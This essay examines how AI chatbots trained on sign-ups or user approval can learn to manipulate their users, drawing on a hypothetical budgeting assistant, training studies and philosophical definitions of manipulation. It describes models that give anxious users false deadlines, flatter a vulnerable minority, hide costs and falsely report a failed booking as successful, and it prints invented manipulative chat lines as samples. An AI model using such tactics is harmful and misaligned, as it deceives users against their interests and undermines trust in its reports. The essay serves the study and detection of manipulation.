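# AI Models Optimised to Manipulate Their Users: How Manipulation Differs from Persuasion and How It Could Be Detected

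## What it means for a model to exploit its users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about money, health, relationships and politics, so the replies can change what people believe and do. Some of this influence is rational persuasion, in which the chatbot gives relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Some of it is manipulation, which bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, though philosophers and regulators disagree about exactly where the boundary is. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for the AI company Google DeepMind, King (2026) illustrates the difference with two models that discuss a healthcare decision. One gives the person facts for a well-informed choice, while the other uses fear to pressure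 them into a choice that damages their health.

A model optimised to manipulate is one whose training or instructions push it towards replies that exploit weaknesses in its users' reasoning. A company may intend this, but it can also happen by accident if the company rewards the model for approval, time spent in the app or sales, and exploiting users turns out to increase these.

### A budgeting assistant

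In a hypothetical case, a company offers a free budgeting app with a chat assistant, and a lender pays the company a commission for every user who takes out a loan. The company trains the assistant on its conversations, giving each a score of 1 if the user signed up for the loan and 0 if not. The loan is available all year on the same terms.

Two users each face a $600 car repair, have $400 in savings and ask whether they should borrow. One writes calmly, and the assistant replies: "You could borrow $600 and repay $690 over a year, so the loan would cost you $90. You also have $400 saved, and some garages let you pay in instalments, so it's worth asking yours before you decide."

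The other user adds that money worries have kept them awake all week. This time the assistant replies: "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. I don't want you to end up without a car. This rate ends tonight, and I'd hate for you to miss it. Shall I start the application now?" The deadline is false, and the reply leaves out the $90, the savings and the garage.

A made-up example shows why training could produce this split. Suppose a fifth of users are anxious. A plain explanation gets 10% of both anxious and calm users to sign up. A false deadline gets 30% of anxious users to sign up but only 5% of calm ones, who find it pushy and leave. Giving everyone the plain explanation yields sign-ups in 10% of conversations, and so does giving everyone the false deadline. Giving anxious users the deadline and calm users the plain explanation yields 14%. Training that rewards sign-ups will therefore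 favour a model that tells the two groups apart, even if nobody at the company thought of it.

The assumption that anxious people respond differently is plausible. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) suggests that fearmongering may work better on a person prone to anxiety. Models have also learned to target users in training experiments, though the users were simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on these users' approval and found that the models learned to single out "gameable" users, who can be led by harmful means to give good feedback. This happened even when only 2% of users were gameable, and the models behaved appropriately with the rest.

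### Where an objective can enter

A chatbot's behaviour comes from several layers, and someone could introduce a harmful objective at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the model learns whatever patterns help it predict. The collection contains sales patter, propaganda and romance scams as well as encyclopaedias. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour by imitation. So a model can produce a false deadline before anyone has rewarded it for doing so. Whoever chooses or supplies the text can shift these tendencies, though the influence of any one document is usually diffuse.

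Later training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. An objective can enter through the example responses, if they demonstrate a hard sell, or through the reward, as it did for the budgeting assistant.

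The operator (the company running the product) can also influence the model through the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Changing it requires no retraining. An operator can write "frighten hesitant users" there, but a blander instruction may be enough. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of moving people towards one side of a policy question. When the prompt also told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the prompt gave only the goal and told the model not to deceive, the figure was still 8.8%. An LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's output) counted these replies, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the result suggests that a reviewer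 who searches system prompts for sinister wording will miss some of the prompts that lead to manipulation.

Developers limit what a system prompt may do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking in which the company's own rules outrank those of outside developers and users, and some rules allow no exceptions. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover a budgeting app that another company builds on the same model. The other company writes the app's system prompt, within OpenAI's rules and usage policies.

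The last layer is memory. Many chatbots store notes about a user and feed them back into later conversations. A note such as "worries about money, responds to deadlines" contains no objective, but a model that already has one can use the note to pursue it. El-Sayed and colleagues rate personalisation as low-risk in itself, since good advice also takes account of the person, but warn that it can make manipulative tactics more effective. The operator decides what the system stores and how it uses that information. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) count profiling through dialogue as a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not make if they understood them. They are concerned that the model infers beliefs and preferences from a long conversation, and that these inferences shape later replies without the user knowing what they are.

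These layers interact, so it is hard to attribute a behaviour to any one of them. If a model gives an anxious user a false deadline, the cause could be imitated sales text, a reward for sign-ups, a line in the prompt, a stored note, or a mixture of these.

### Three routes to an exploitative model

The layers describe where an objective enters, but they do not identify who put it there. What an investigator should expect to find depends partly on who did.

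An operator may choose the goal. The budgeting company might decide that anxious customers are its best market and write this into the prompt, the example conversations or the reward. Such a decision should leave business records, such as drafts of the prompt, the code that computes the reward, sales targets and meeting minutes. If the goal is in the system prompt, the behaviour should also largely disappear when a tester runs the same model without that prompt, but it will remain if the goal was trained into the model.

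The goal may instead emerge when the operator rewards something that sounds harmless and manipulation is one way to get more of it. If the reward comes from users' ratings, a model can earn good ratings by influencing users instead of serving them well, which researchers call feedback gaming. A mild version occurred in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's trials had looked good because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company began withdrawing the update four days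 after the rollout started.

An emergent objective therefore leaves no memo recommending manipulation, but the training should have included a reward that a model could game. If the developer has kept copies of the model from different stages of training, the tactic should become more common across them as the reward rises. It should also be most common where it raises the reward most. The budgeting assistant's false deadlines, for example, would cluster among anxious users, and their effect would look like a healthy increase in sign-ups on the company's dashboard.

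Someone may also plant the goal secretly. An employee, a contractor, a supplier of training data or an intruder could add examples that teach the assistant to favour one lender, perhaps only when a user mentions a particular employer. Williams and colleagues note that some users may also poison the data by strategically giving feedback that encourages harmful behaviour. Signs of secret planting would be model behaviour unexplained by the operator's own records, training examples whose origin nobody can account for, or benefits going to somebody other than the operator.

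In security research, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Williams and colleagues describe the selective behaviour of their own models as a kind of backdoor that training produced without any attacker. Finding that a cue triggers manipulation therefore does not prove sabotage or show who, if anyone, was responsible.

The distinction between a chosen goal and an emergent one is also not always clear. Suppose the budgeting company never asks for manipulation, but sees complaints about false deadlines, notices that sign-ups are rising and leaves the reward unchanged. Its files might look much like those of a company that had not foreseen the manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intention can be attributed in such cases without finding it inside the machine, based on the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the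 user's intention or the system's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability works as it does in negligence, so a company that should have foreseen the harm can be at fault even if it did not intend it.

Developers' public statements of intent are some evidence here, but only about the goals that a developer chooses. In one document, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI also acknowledges there that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the document's rules.

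### Weaknesses and the tactics that exploit them

Manipulation works on cognitive blind spots, which are predictable weaknesses in a user's judgement, or gaps in what the user can see, that a system can exploit without the user noticing. The most useful classification of the tactics is by El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They reviewed research from psychology, behavioural science and human–computer interaction, held workshops with academics, and sorted the ways a model can persuade into six mechanisms: trust and rapport; anthropomorphism (seeming human); personalisation; deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as threats and scapegoating; and changes to how a choice is presented. They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the most likely to harm a person's decision-making.

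The list is explicitly a starting point. Much of the evidence behind it concerns people influencing people, so it is a better guide to which tactics a chatbot might use than to how well they work in a chat. It also omits false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier taxonomy, added that tactic when they reduced the list to eight cues that a judge could look for in transcripts.

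The chat lines below are invented, and all of them could come from the budgeting assistant.

| Weakness | Tactic | What it sounds like in a chat | Place in the 2024 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices under time pressure | False urgency or scarcity | "This rate ends tonight. Shall I lock it in?" | Absent; among the cues of Akbulut and colleagues |
| Wish to fit in | Social conformity pressure | "Almost everyone your age has already done this." | Manipulative strategies |
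| Guilt | Appeal to guilt | "Your children are counting on you to sort this out." | Manipulative strategies |
| Fear | Exaggerated or invented danger | "One more missed bill and you could lose your home." | Manipulative strategies |
| Desire for validation | Flattery and sycophancy | "You have great instincts about money. Trust them." | Trust and rapport |
| Uncertainty about one's own memory or judgement | Induced self-doubt, or gaslighting | "You told me yesterday you wanted this. Are you sure you're remembering it right?" | Manipulative strategies |
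| Preference for short-term reward | Unsupported promise of quick relief | "You'll have $600 by lunchtime and your worries will be over." | Manipulative strategies |
| Inability to see what the system did | False report or omission | "I've compared every lender, and this is the best deal." (It checked one.) | Deception and lack of transparency |

Almost every line in the table could be honest in other circumstances. Some rates do end tonight, and some people are one bill away from losing their home. Whether a line is manipulative depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation, which is a problem for any method that scans transcripts for suspicious phrases.

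The self-doubt row is epistemic manipulation, which acts on what a person believes, how they weigh evidence or whom they trust. It may do more lasting damage than a false deadline. A user who finds out that the rate did not end tonight learns something about the assistant, but a user who has come to distrust their own memory is less able to discover that it misled them.

The final row describes a lack of information and has little to do with biased judgement. A careful, confident person who cannot see which lenders the assistant checked is as exposed as anyone else. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket, and the user could not see the failure. Training on user feedback taught the model to report that the booking had succeeded. The researchers list two of the table's other weaknesses, the liking for validation and short-sightedness, among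 the reasons real users' feedback might reward harmful behaviour.

To test whether people notice dark patterns in chatbot replies, Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular users and showed each of them eleven pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply contained a dark pattern and the other did not. Participants readily noticed simulated authority, privacy intrusions and apparent commercial agendas. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. All the participants were under 30. They also saw a neutral version beside each manipulative one, which ordinary users do not, so people probably notice dark patterns less often in daily use.

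Conversation also gives these tactics advantages they lack on a web page with a countdown clock. El-Sayed and colleagues mention that a model can adjust to the user's last message, that it can spread its influence over many small steps, and that no human reviews most of the exchanges. If the anxious user hesitates over the deadline, the assistant can try to make them feel guilty instead.

### Can, does, and was optimised to

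Three claims about a model are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that it can manipulate people, that it does, and that somebody or something optimised it to do so.

To show that a model can manipulate, researchers measure its efficacy, meaning how far its influence changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Akbulut and colleagues did this with 10,101 participants, some of whom talked to the model while others read static information cards. Telling the model to manipulate is legitimate in such a test, because the aim is to find out what it can do. But people who change their minds after a chat may have responded to a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy. To attribute the change to manipulation, researchers need a further step, such as comparing a version of the model that uses manipulative tactics with one that does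 not.

To claim that a model does manipulate is to make a claim about its propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics in given conditions. The conditions have to resemble real use, with the operator's actual prompt and realistic users. High propensity does not imply high efficacy. In the same study, people moved less towards the model's position when its replies appealed to fear or guilt. This was only a correlation, and the model may have made more such appeals to people who resisted.

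An average rate of manipulation can hide which users are affected. A model that manipulates the same 2% of users in every conversation, and nobody else, has an overall rate of 2%, as does a model that manipulates every user in one out of fifty conversations. The first is far more worrying, but a random sample of transcripts might not distinguish them. A matched-user test, in which the tester sends conversations that differ only in one trait of the user, such as anxiety, and compares the replies, might do so.

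The claim that a model was optimised to manipulate is about its history. Carroll and colleagues offer a useful distinction between incentive and intent. An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the reward the system receives in training. The budgeting assistant's message raises the user's fear, which raises the chance of a sign-up, which in turn raises the reward. But an incentive alone does not show that the model acts on it, since training may have been too short or the data too thin for the model to find the tactic. They therefore add intent, which they define without any claim about minds. A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One sign would be that it adapts when the effects of its actions change.

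For the budgeting assistant, an investigator could check whether false deadlines were rare before the sign-up training and common after it. The investigator could also retrain a copy with a different reward, such as one given only if the user is still glad of the loan three months later, and see whether false deadlines become less common. If they increased after the sign-up training and decreased under the new reward, there would be a strong case that the original reward produced the behaviour, whatever anyone at the company had intended.

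An outsider who can only chat with the model can do neither. They can show that the model gives false deadlines to anxious users but not to calm ones, and that this difference earns the company money. But a model that had merely learned the habits of human salespeople from its pretraining text might behave the same way.

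## How manipulation differs from persuasion

If a model claims that a loan has a deadline, an investigator can check the claim against the lender's terms. Guilt, flattery and selective emphasis are harder to classify, because philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Depending on the definition, the evidence would be in the model's reply, in the user's mind, or in the reward used to train the model.

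The most useful survey of the debate is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), by the philosopher Robert Noggle. Noggle defends one of the competing accounts but openly discusses its problems. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues instead use "persuasion" for any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. A study of AI "persuasion" may therefore measure both rational persuasion and manipulation.

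### Coercion, deception and nudging

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. If the budgeting app froze a user's savings until they took the loan, a user who was thinking clearly would sign to get their savings back. The false deadline leaves every option open but leads the user to misjudge them. The philosopher Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

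Some pressure falls short of coercion. An early account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describes a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but gives in because refusing would be awkward. Many philosophers call this manipulation, although nobody has tricked the patient. Manipulation is hard to define in large part because it seems to include both trickery and pressure, which have little in common.

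Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Akbulut et al. and Carroll et al. both treat it as a special case of manipulation. But people can also manipulate with the truth. In an example from Carroll et al., someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

A nudge predictably changes what people choose by changing how the options are presented, without removing any options or altering financial incentives. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because switching takes effort. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. There is no consensus on which nudges are manipulative. Defenders point out that a doctor has to state the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy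 replies that you can't avoid bumping into people on a packed train, but that doesn't entitle you to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a chatbot has to mention either the monthly payment or the total cost first, but this would not excuse an operator who tried both orders and kept the one that left more users unaware of the total cost.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but as a definition this is either too narrow or too broad. If bypassing reason means avoiding thought altogether, the definition fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and the viewer buys a drink without thinking about it. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well.) But it excludes guilt trips, peer pressure and most of the manipulation a chatbot could do.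 A user who borrows money because the assistant said "your children are counting on you" has thought about the decision, but gave too much weight to something the assistant had exaggerated. If bypassing reason means any non-rational influence, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview.

Several philosophers have therefore proposed that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. Akbulut and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as circumventing "or depreciating" the capacity to reason. It seems right to measure manipulation against this account, but only if there is some standard of good reasoning for comparison.

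Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers such a standard. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The account also explains what is wrong with the budgeting assistant's reply, which leaves the anxious user with a false belief about the deadline and too little attention on the $90.

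Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must produce a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, since a teenager who asks for a phone forty times may leave the parent with neither. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, responds by defining manipulation more broadly as influence that works by introducing a mistake. Pressure qualifies because the person who gives in acts against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. But a parent might reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and then it is hard to say what the mistake was.

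Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own, so a salesman who sincerely believes a terrible loan is a good one is wrong but isn't manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats this focus on the influencer as the defining feature of Noggle's approach. The approach is hard to apply to chatbots because it is unclear what a chatbot's own ideals are. An evaluator could approximate them by asking the model neutrally whether the loan is a good idea, then comparing the answer with what it tells a customer. Other philosophers avoid the problem by using objective standards.

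Anne Barnhill adds to the definition that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their interest, or probably not in their interest in the present context. This brings the concept closer to exploitation, which is what people mostly worry about with commercial chatbots. It also means that an evaluator has to establish more than a false belief.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* that the essential feature of manipulation is hidden influence. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The budgeting assistant example strongly supports this view, because the anxious user can see that the message is emotional but can't see that a calm user with the same savings and repair bill received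 the price and a suggestion to ask the garage about instalments.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk collects cases of manipulation that isn't hidden. In one, from Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels her trip, though what he is doing is obvious. In another, an online marketer approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

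A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that someone who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so they have merely acted for bad reasons. This is not very convincing in the marketer's case, because her expertise doesn't seem to help. Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a car salesman's ploy stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, although the salesman has done nothing different. Whether a ploy counts as manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim is, which would favour educating users over restraining companies. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this, but Klenk notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that version.

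Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method to bring it about, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons they have to do so. For example, push notifications from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if its designers would have kept them even if they gave users no reason to meditate, perhaps because notifications increase use of the app. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now prefers the word "indifference", because "carelessness" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

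This is the account that best fits a system optimised for a single number, because a reward that counts only sign-ups doesn't measure whether users understood the loan. The budgeting assistant's training kept the plain explanation for calm users because it won more sign-ups from them than the false deadline did, and would have dropped it if something else had worked better. Oddly, this makes even the honest reply manipulative if the training process counts as the influencer. Klenk accepts that the account covers a lot, including much ordinary selling and some parenting, and responds that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it means an evaluator who finds indifference still has to show that something bad is happening.

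Two books from 2025 question the value of a precise definition. Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. In Cohen's view, cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, depending on factors such as whether the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency or has unwanted effects. Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, because it helps ease social friction, for instance when someone calms a nervous guest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that.

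It is sensible to evaluate chatbots by reporting specific behaviours. For example, if an evaluation found that an assistant gave false deadlines to anxious users in 40% of chats, people could check and act on that finding without first choosing between Noggle's and Klenk's definitions of manipulation. The definitions still matter for cases that involve no falsehood.

### Intent when the influencer is a machine

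Most of these accounts assume that a manipulator acts with intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever produces the most purchases. It could easily settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. Some philosophers might conclude that manipulation needs no intent, or that the algorithm does not manipulate. Others say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care.

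Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware that they aim to. They need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and seem meant to, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests focusing on influence that is not accidental, which can include influence by generative AI.

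Carroll and colleagues break the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. To find incentives, they suggest a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to its reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path from decision to reward runs through it. For the budgeting assistant, one path runs through the user's fear and another through the user's understanding of the price. The assistant can therefore earn the same reward by frightening people or by informing them, and what it learns to do depends partly on which works better. Rewards that cover a longer period create more opportunities for manipulation, because making someone dependent takes more than one message.

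Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Hal Ashton, modelled on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The budgeting assistant could have given the plain explanation, can observe whether the user signs up, and earns reward for sign-ups. It is difficult to tell from outside whether it foresees the effect of a false deadline, because an evaluator can't directly read a language model's picture of the world.

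It is easier to observe whether a system adapts, so one functional test of intent is to check whether its behaviour changes when its influence stops working. For the budgeting assistant, a tester could simulate users who are just as anxious but are put off by deadlines. If the assistant switches from the deadline to guilt after a message or two, it is adjusting its method to keep its influence. If it keeps repeating the deadline, it may only be reproducing a habit.

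The company could still be responsible even if the behaviour is a habit. A model's parameters are usually fixed once training ends, so the assistant might continue to invent deadlines long after the lender stopped paying commission. The adaptation could be happening during training instead, which a test of the finished model alone would miss, so the developer would also have to retrain a copy with a different reward to see whether the behaviour changes. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company's repeated retraining and adjustment can push a system towards whatever is most profitable, even when each round of training optimises only for short-term results.

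Another limit of the functional test is that good teachers pass it too. A maths tutor who drops an explanation that isn't working is adapting to influence a student. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. The test can therefore show that influence is purposeful, but an evaluator needs other evidence to show that it is manipulative.

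Covertness is an imperfect test for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues propose that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. But a daughter who resents her father's guilt trip about going to New York hasn't agreed to it, and she isn't coerced either, because she could still go. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them encourages them to say yes, and even its designers may not know how it did so. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reasonably treats covertness as a good proxy, since more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but says regulators need to consider cases where relying on it backfires.

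### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests. By their definition, manipulation always involves process harm but not always outcome harm.

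A definition of manipulation based only on results would leave out most of the attempts in the made-up budgeting app example. Of 100 anxious users who receive the false deadline, 30 take the loan. Ten would have taken it after a plain explanation, so if those ten are among the 30, the deadline changed 20 decisions. An evaluator who counts only harmful results would therefore record at most 20 cases of manipulation, although the assistant used the false deadline on all 100 users. The other 80 include users who were suspicious, users whose partner talked them out of the loan, and users who were going to borrow anyway.

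Before a model is released, there are no outcomes to measure, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it. They can, however, observe what the model tries to do. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to look beyond outcomes, even though some legal definitions, including the EU AI Act's, centre on significant harm. They add that small harms to individuals may become large ones across a society.

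Outcome harm also needs a baseline. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, but it's often unclear what would have happened instead. The anxious user might have received an honest explanation, used a different app or borrowed from a worse lender. Comparing people with how they were before the conversation doesn't work, since people change their minds all the time, often for the better. For a budgeting app, the honest explanation seems the fairest baseline, but for political beliefs any baseline is likely to be contentious.

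### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant tells a user that the money would arrive within an hour, that the garage could start tomorrow and that most borrowers repay on time. All of this is true, but the assistant doesn't mention the $90 or the user's savings. For Noggle the problem is misplaced attention, while for Klenk whether this is manipulation depends on why these facts were chosen. The user's expectations also matter. A lawyer's closing speech is one-sided, but everyone in court knows this and the other side speaks too. Someone who opens a budgeting app reasonably expects balance, so the selection is manipulative if the missing facts would have mattered to their decision. A rule against all one-sidedness would go too far, because it would rule out even the control condition in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, where participants read cards selected to favour one option.

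A warm tone is weaker evidence of manipulation. "That sounds exhausting" is a decent thing to say to someone who hasn't slept for a week, and it may help them to think. Warmth becomes a problem if it makes people trust the assistant more than its accuracy justifies. An evaluator could test for this by giving people correct and incorrect advice, each in warm and neutral versions. If warmth makes people accept both kinds of advice more readily, it is reducing their scrutiny. It would also be suspicious if the assistant were warm only when it was trying to sell a loan.

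Agreement is harder to classify, because the user may want it. Someone who writes "I think borrowing is the smart move, don't you?" will be pleased to hear yes, and the yes doesn't look like hidden influence, but the user thinks they are getting an opinion. If the assistant would have agreed just as warmly with a user in the same position who opposed borrowing, its yes carries no information, and most people would value it less if they knew. This can be manipulation on the hidden-influence view as well as on Klenk's. The case is different when a user explicitly asks for uncritical support, because they know not to treat the praise as an opinion.

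A sales bot that announces its commission is the hardest case for the hidden-influence view. Users learn its motive, but not that it gives false deadlines only to anxious people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested much fuller disclosure with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that exposed manipulative tactics in the replies and the incentives those tactics might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

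This large effect suggests that much of the shift depended on secrecy, though about a fifth of it remained after disclosure. On the hidden-influence view, any influence that a user fully understood was no longer manipulation, whereas Klenk would say that the chatbot was manipulating throughout. The experiment can't settle this, because some of the remaining shift may have come from ordinary arguments or from people not taking in the disclosures. A one-line notice about commission should not reassure anyone very much, since Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure alone had little effect or backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

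Finally, the assistant might manipulate a user for their own good. It correctly judges that the loan is a bad idea, but falsely says that a missed payment could cost them their home. The user stays out of debt, so there is no outcome harm. Noggle and Klenk would still call this manipulation. Whether Barnhill would is less clear, because her account depends on what such false beliefs typically do to people. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to think this kind of manipulation is wrong. It fails to respect the user's autonomy, and outsiders usually know less about a person's life than the person does. The second reason is a serious objection when a chatbot has seen only a few messages and doesn't know that the user will lose their job without a car.

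Whether influence counts as manipulation can depend on whether the user consented to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. A user who has told an app to nag them about saving has little reason to object when it does. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence than consent in advance, because the influence may have produced it.

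### What an evaluator would have to observe

A transcript on its own is rarely enough under any of these definitions.

| Definition | What the evaluator would have to observe | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or impairing reason | The user deliberates less, or less well, than after a plain explanation | An experiment comparing what users remember and understand after each reply |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | The reply aims at a false belief, misplaced attention or an unsuitable emotion | The facts of the case; the model's answer when someone asks it neutrally |
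| Faulty mental state against self-interest (Barnhill) | The user falls short of these ideals in a way that typically works against their interests | The facts of the case, plus data on how similar users fared |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | The user does not know how the system is influencing them and could not easily find out | Interviews after the chat; replies to users who differ in one trait |
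| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | The operator or training process would have kept the tactic even if it revealed no reasons to the user | Design records; the reward; retraining with a different reward |
| Incentive and functional intent (Carroll and colleagues) | The tactic raises reward, and becomes rarer or changes when it stops doing so | Tests with users who respond differently; retraining without the payoff |
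| Harmful outcome | The user ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence | A control group; later data on debts, regret or health |

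## Training experiments: what models learn when rewarded for users' reactions

In a training experiment, researchers choose the reward, so they know which objective shaped the model. The weakness is usually the source of the reward. Training a chatbot on vulnerable people until it harmed them would be unethical, so the experiments with the most alarming results used language models to simulate users.

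### Why a small minority of users can matter

In the budgeting example, targeting increased the model's reward when a fifth of users were anxious. It can also do so when the vulnerable group is tiny. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable (all the numbers here are invented). These users reward an honest reply with 0.6 and a flattering one with 0.9. Everyone else finds flattery irritating, and rewards honesty with 0.7 and flattery with 0.2.

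| What the model does | Reward from gameable users (2%) | Reward from other users (98%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.698 |
| Always flattering | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only gameable users | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

If the model had to treat all users alike, the 2% who respond well to flattery would be protected, because flattering everyone would irritate the other 98% and score very badly. But, as in the budgeting example, a model that can tell the groups apart earns the most by flattering only the 2%.

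The overall gain is only 0.006, which a developer watching the average would probably take for noise or a slight improvement. But training adjusts the model on individual conversations, and flattery raises the reward by 0.3 in a conversation with a gameable user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict what people will like, and its predictions can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the replies it badly overrates. In the illustration, feedback is reliable for 98% of users, and the problem comes entirely from the other 2%.

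Targeting raises the model's reward only if it is fairly accurate. If the model puts the probability that a user is gameable at *q*, the average reward is 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) for flattery and 0.6*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) for honesty, so flattery is the better choice only when *q* is above 0.625. Since just one user in fifty is gameable, a cue would have to be about 82 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise *q* to that level. A single remark is unlikely to be that strong a cue. But four independent cues would be enough if each were just over three times as common among gameable users, and a long conversation or a stored profile might well contain four.

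The model also has to produce the tactic by chance before training can reinforce it. If 2% of users are gameable and the model flatters one user in a thousand at random, it will flatter a gameable user about once in 50,000 conversations. In an app with a million conversations a day, that would happen about twenty times daily.

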